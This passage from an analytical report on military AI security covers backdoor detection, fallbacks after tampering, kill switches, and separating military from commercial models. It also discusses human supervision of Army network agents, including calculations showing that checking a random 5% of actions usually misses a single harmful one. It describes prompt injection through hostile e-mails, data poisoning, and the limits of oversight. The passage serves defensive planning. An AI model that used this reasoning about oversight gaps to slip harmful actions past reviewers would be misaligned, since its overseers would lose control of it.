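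Combined checks do seem to work better when they differ more from each other. In TrojAI, combinations of backdoor detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, though Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors gave uneven results on data held back for later tests. For the missing trucks, a radar or a patrol is probably a better check than another image model, because paint that fools a camera won't usually fool a radar or a soldier. But radar adds weight and cost, and a patrol puts soldiers at risk.

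### Carrying on without the AI

A manual fallback works even if nobody knows how the enemy got in. Staff need maps, reports and enough practice to plan without the AI. If 1,000 people practised one day every three months, that would take 4,000 working days a year, the equivalent of about 18 full-time jobs. Planning would also be slower during a real failure, so commanders would have to decide in advance which tasks to drop.

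Rolling back to an earlier model is faster if the army knows the date of the tampering, but the older model may not recognise vehicles that the enemy introduced later. Staff should therefore test it on recent pictures before they need it.

Shutting a system down requires someone who can authorise it at any hour and a way to warn every other unit that uses the same model. Hershkovitz recommends war games in which AI gives plausible but unreliable answers, to see how analysts and commanders react. An enemy might deliberately trigger a shutdown, but a unit that has rehearsed one will lose less from it.

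A kill switch works only on systems that can receive the signal. An offensive agent on an isolated enemy network might never get it, so the agent would need a fixed time limit built in before release.

### Should military models be separate from commercial ones?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that it "may be necessary to insulate military AI systems" from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Their main security argument is that commercial AI developers can't document everything that goes into their models, as builders of military and safety-critical systems normally must. Commercial developers train on enormous amounts of web data and employ many people to label examples and rate answers, any of whom could corrupt the model. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that later training or added safeguards can fix this, and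 say it may be impossible to make these models secure enough for military use.

They also want to keep personal data out of commercial models because an enemy could use those models to find and track people. This risk is separate from subversion, but it strengthens their case for keeping military and commercial systems apart. In Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, West adds that voluntary principles are not enough because the government keeps making exceptions to speed up adoption.

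Defence officials mostly respond by pointing to capability and speed. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Army officials say that adversaries are already using AI against the United States and that the technology is too powerful not to use. A separate general-purpose model would probably be weaker as well as expensive. Training even a fairly small one takes hundreds of billions of tokens, and an armed force probably could not find enough text whose origins are fully recorded. Building one would also take much longer than the 30 days Hegseth allows for deploying a new commercial model.

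Khlaaf and colleagues reply that smaller models built for one military task can do it better than a general model. But they concede that military-only models would still make mistakes and could leak training data through their answers. They therefore ask governments to assess whether such models are feasible and more accurate.

Separate models would reduce the danger from poisoned web pages and outside labellers. They would not protect against painted trucks, and a military-only chatbot could still follow instructions hidden in a document. The proposal makes most sense for recognition models, since an army can collect and label many of its own pictures. For an office assistant, limiting access to files would probably do more good for less money.

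### Vendor or armed force?

Emil Michael said that AI companies must safeguard their models. Stassis reports that he was talking about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, mainly meaning what other people might do with them. His remark therefore doesn't settle who has to secure a military system, because a company could prevent all such misuse and still supply the Army with an assistant that follows instructions in a hostile e-mail.

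It seems sensible to assign each defence to whoever can carry it out. Only the vendor can clean the pretraining data, sign each new version and train the model to resist injection, though others can do that training if the vendor releases the weights. Only the armed force can decide which files an assistant may open, which sensors check a recognition model, and who may switch the system off. Both need to test the model, because the vendor knows it better and the force knows what it is connected to.

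A contract could require the vendor to report any weakness it discovers and announce every update in time for testing. But the contract can't transfer all the risk to the vendor. If an army gives an assistant access to every file in a headquarters, even a careful vendor can't prevent a large leak when an attack succeeds.

### Can people supervise agents at this speed?

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for network operations. The agents practise in a sandbox, a closed test environment, before people let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that people currently supervise all this work. The agents check in with a human team every day, and a board decides which tasks they may do alone.

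Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". He treats each one like a new human operator, with few permissions at first, and wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". This is a cautious start, but months of good behaviour on ordinary work, like the 10,000 clean tests, don't show how an agent will react to text that an enemy has written for it. An agent also differs from a human operator because every copy of it may have the same weakness. The board should see how an agent did against a red team before letting it work alone.

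The other difficulty is that agents work faster than people can check them. Eubank says an agent can do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as the officer would need to do it, a full check takes 12.5 days, and keeping up with one agent would take six or seven reviewers. The task force began with nearly a dozen people, who could fully check the work of about two agents if they did nothing else.

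In practice, people will have to check a sample of an agent's actions. If reviewers look at a random 5%, they have a 95% chance of missing an attack that needs only one harmful action. If the attack needs ten, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40), though possibly only after the damage is done. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a single deliberate harmful action, though it works reasonably well for measuring ordinary mistakes.

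Human approval can still work for a small number of serious actions if software makes the agent wait for it. The planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents will be difficult to supervise even this way. According to Biddle, "neutralizing" a target could mean disabling it temporarily or deleting something from it. A commander might let an agent disable a target without approval but require approval for a deletion. An agent on an isolated network can't request approval, so the commander would have to approve the deletion before the mission or forbid it.
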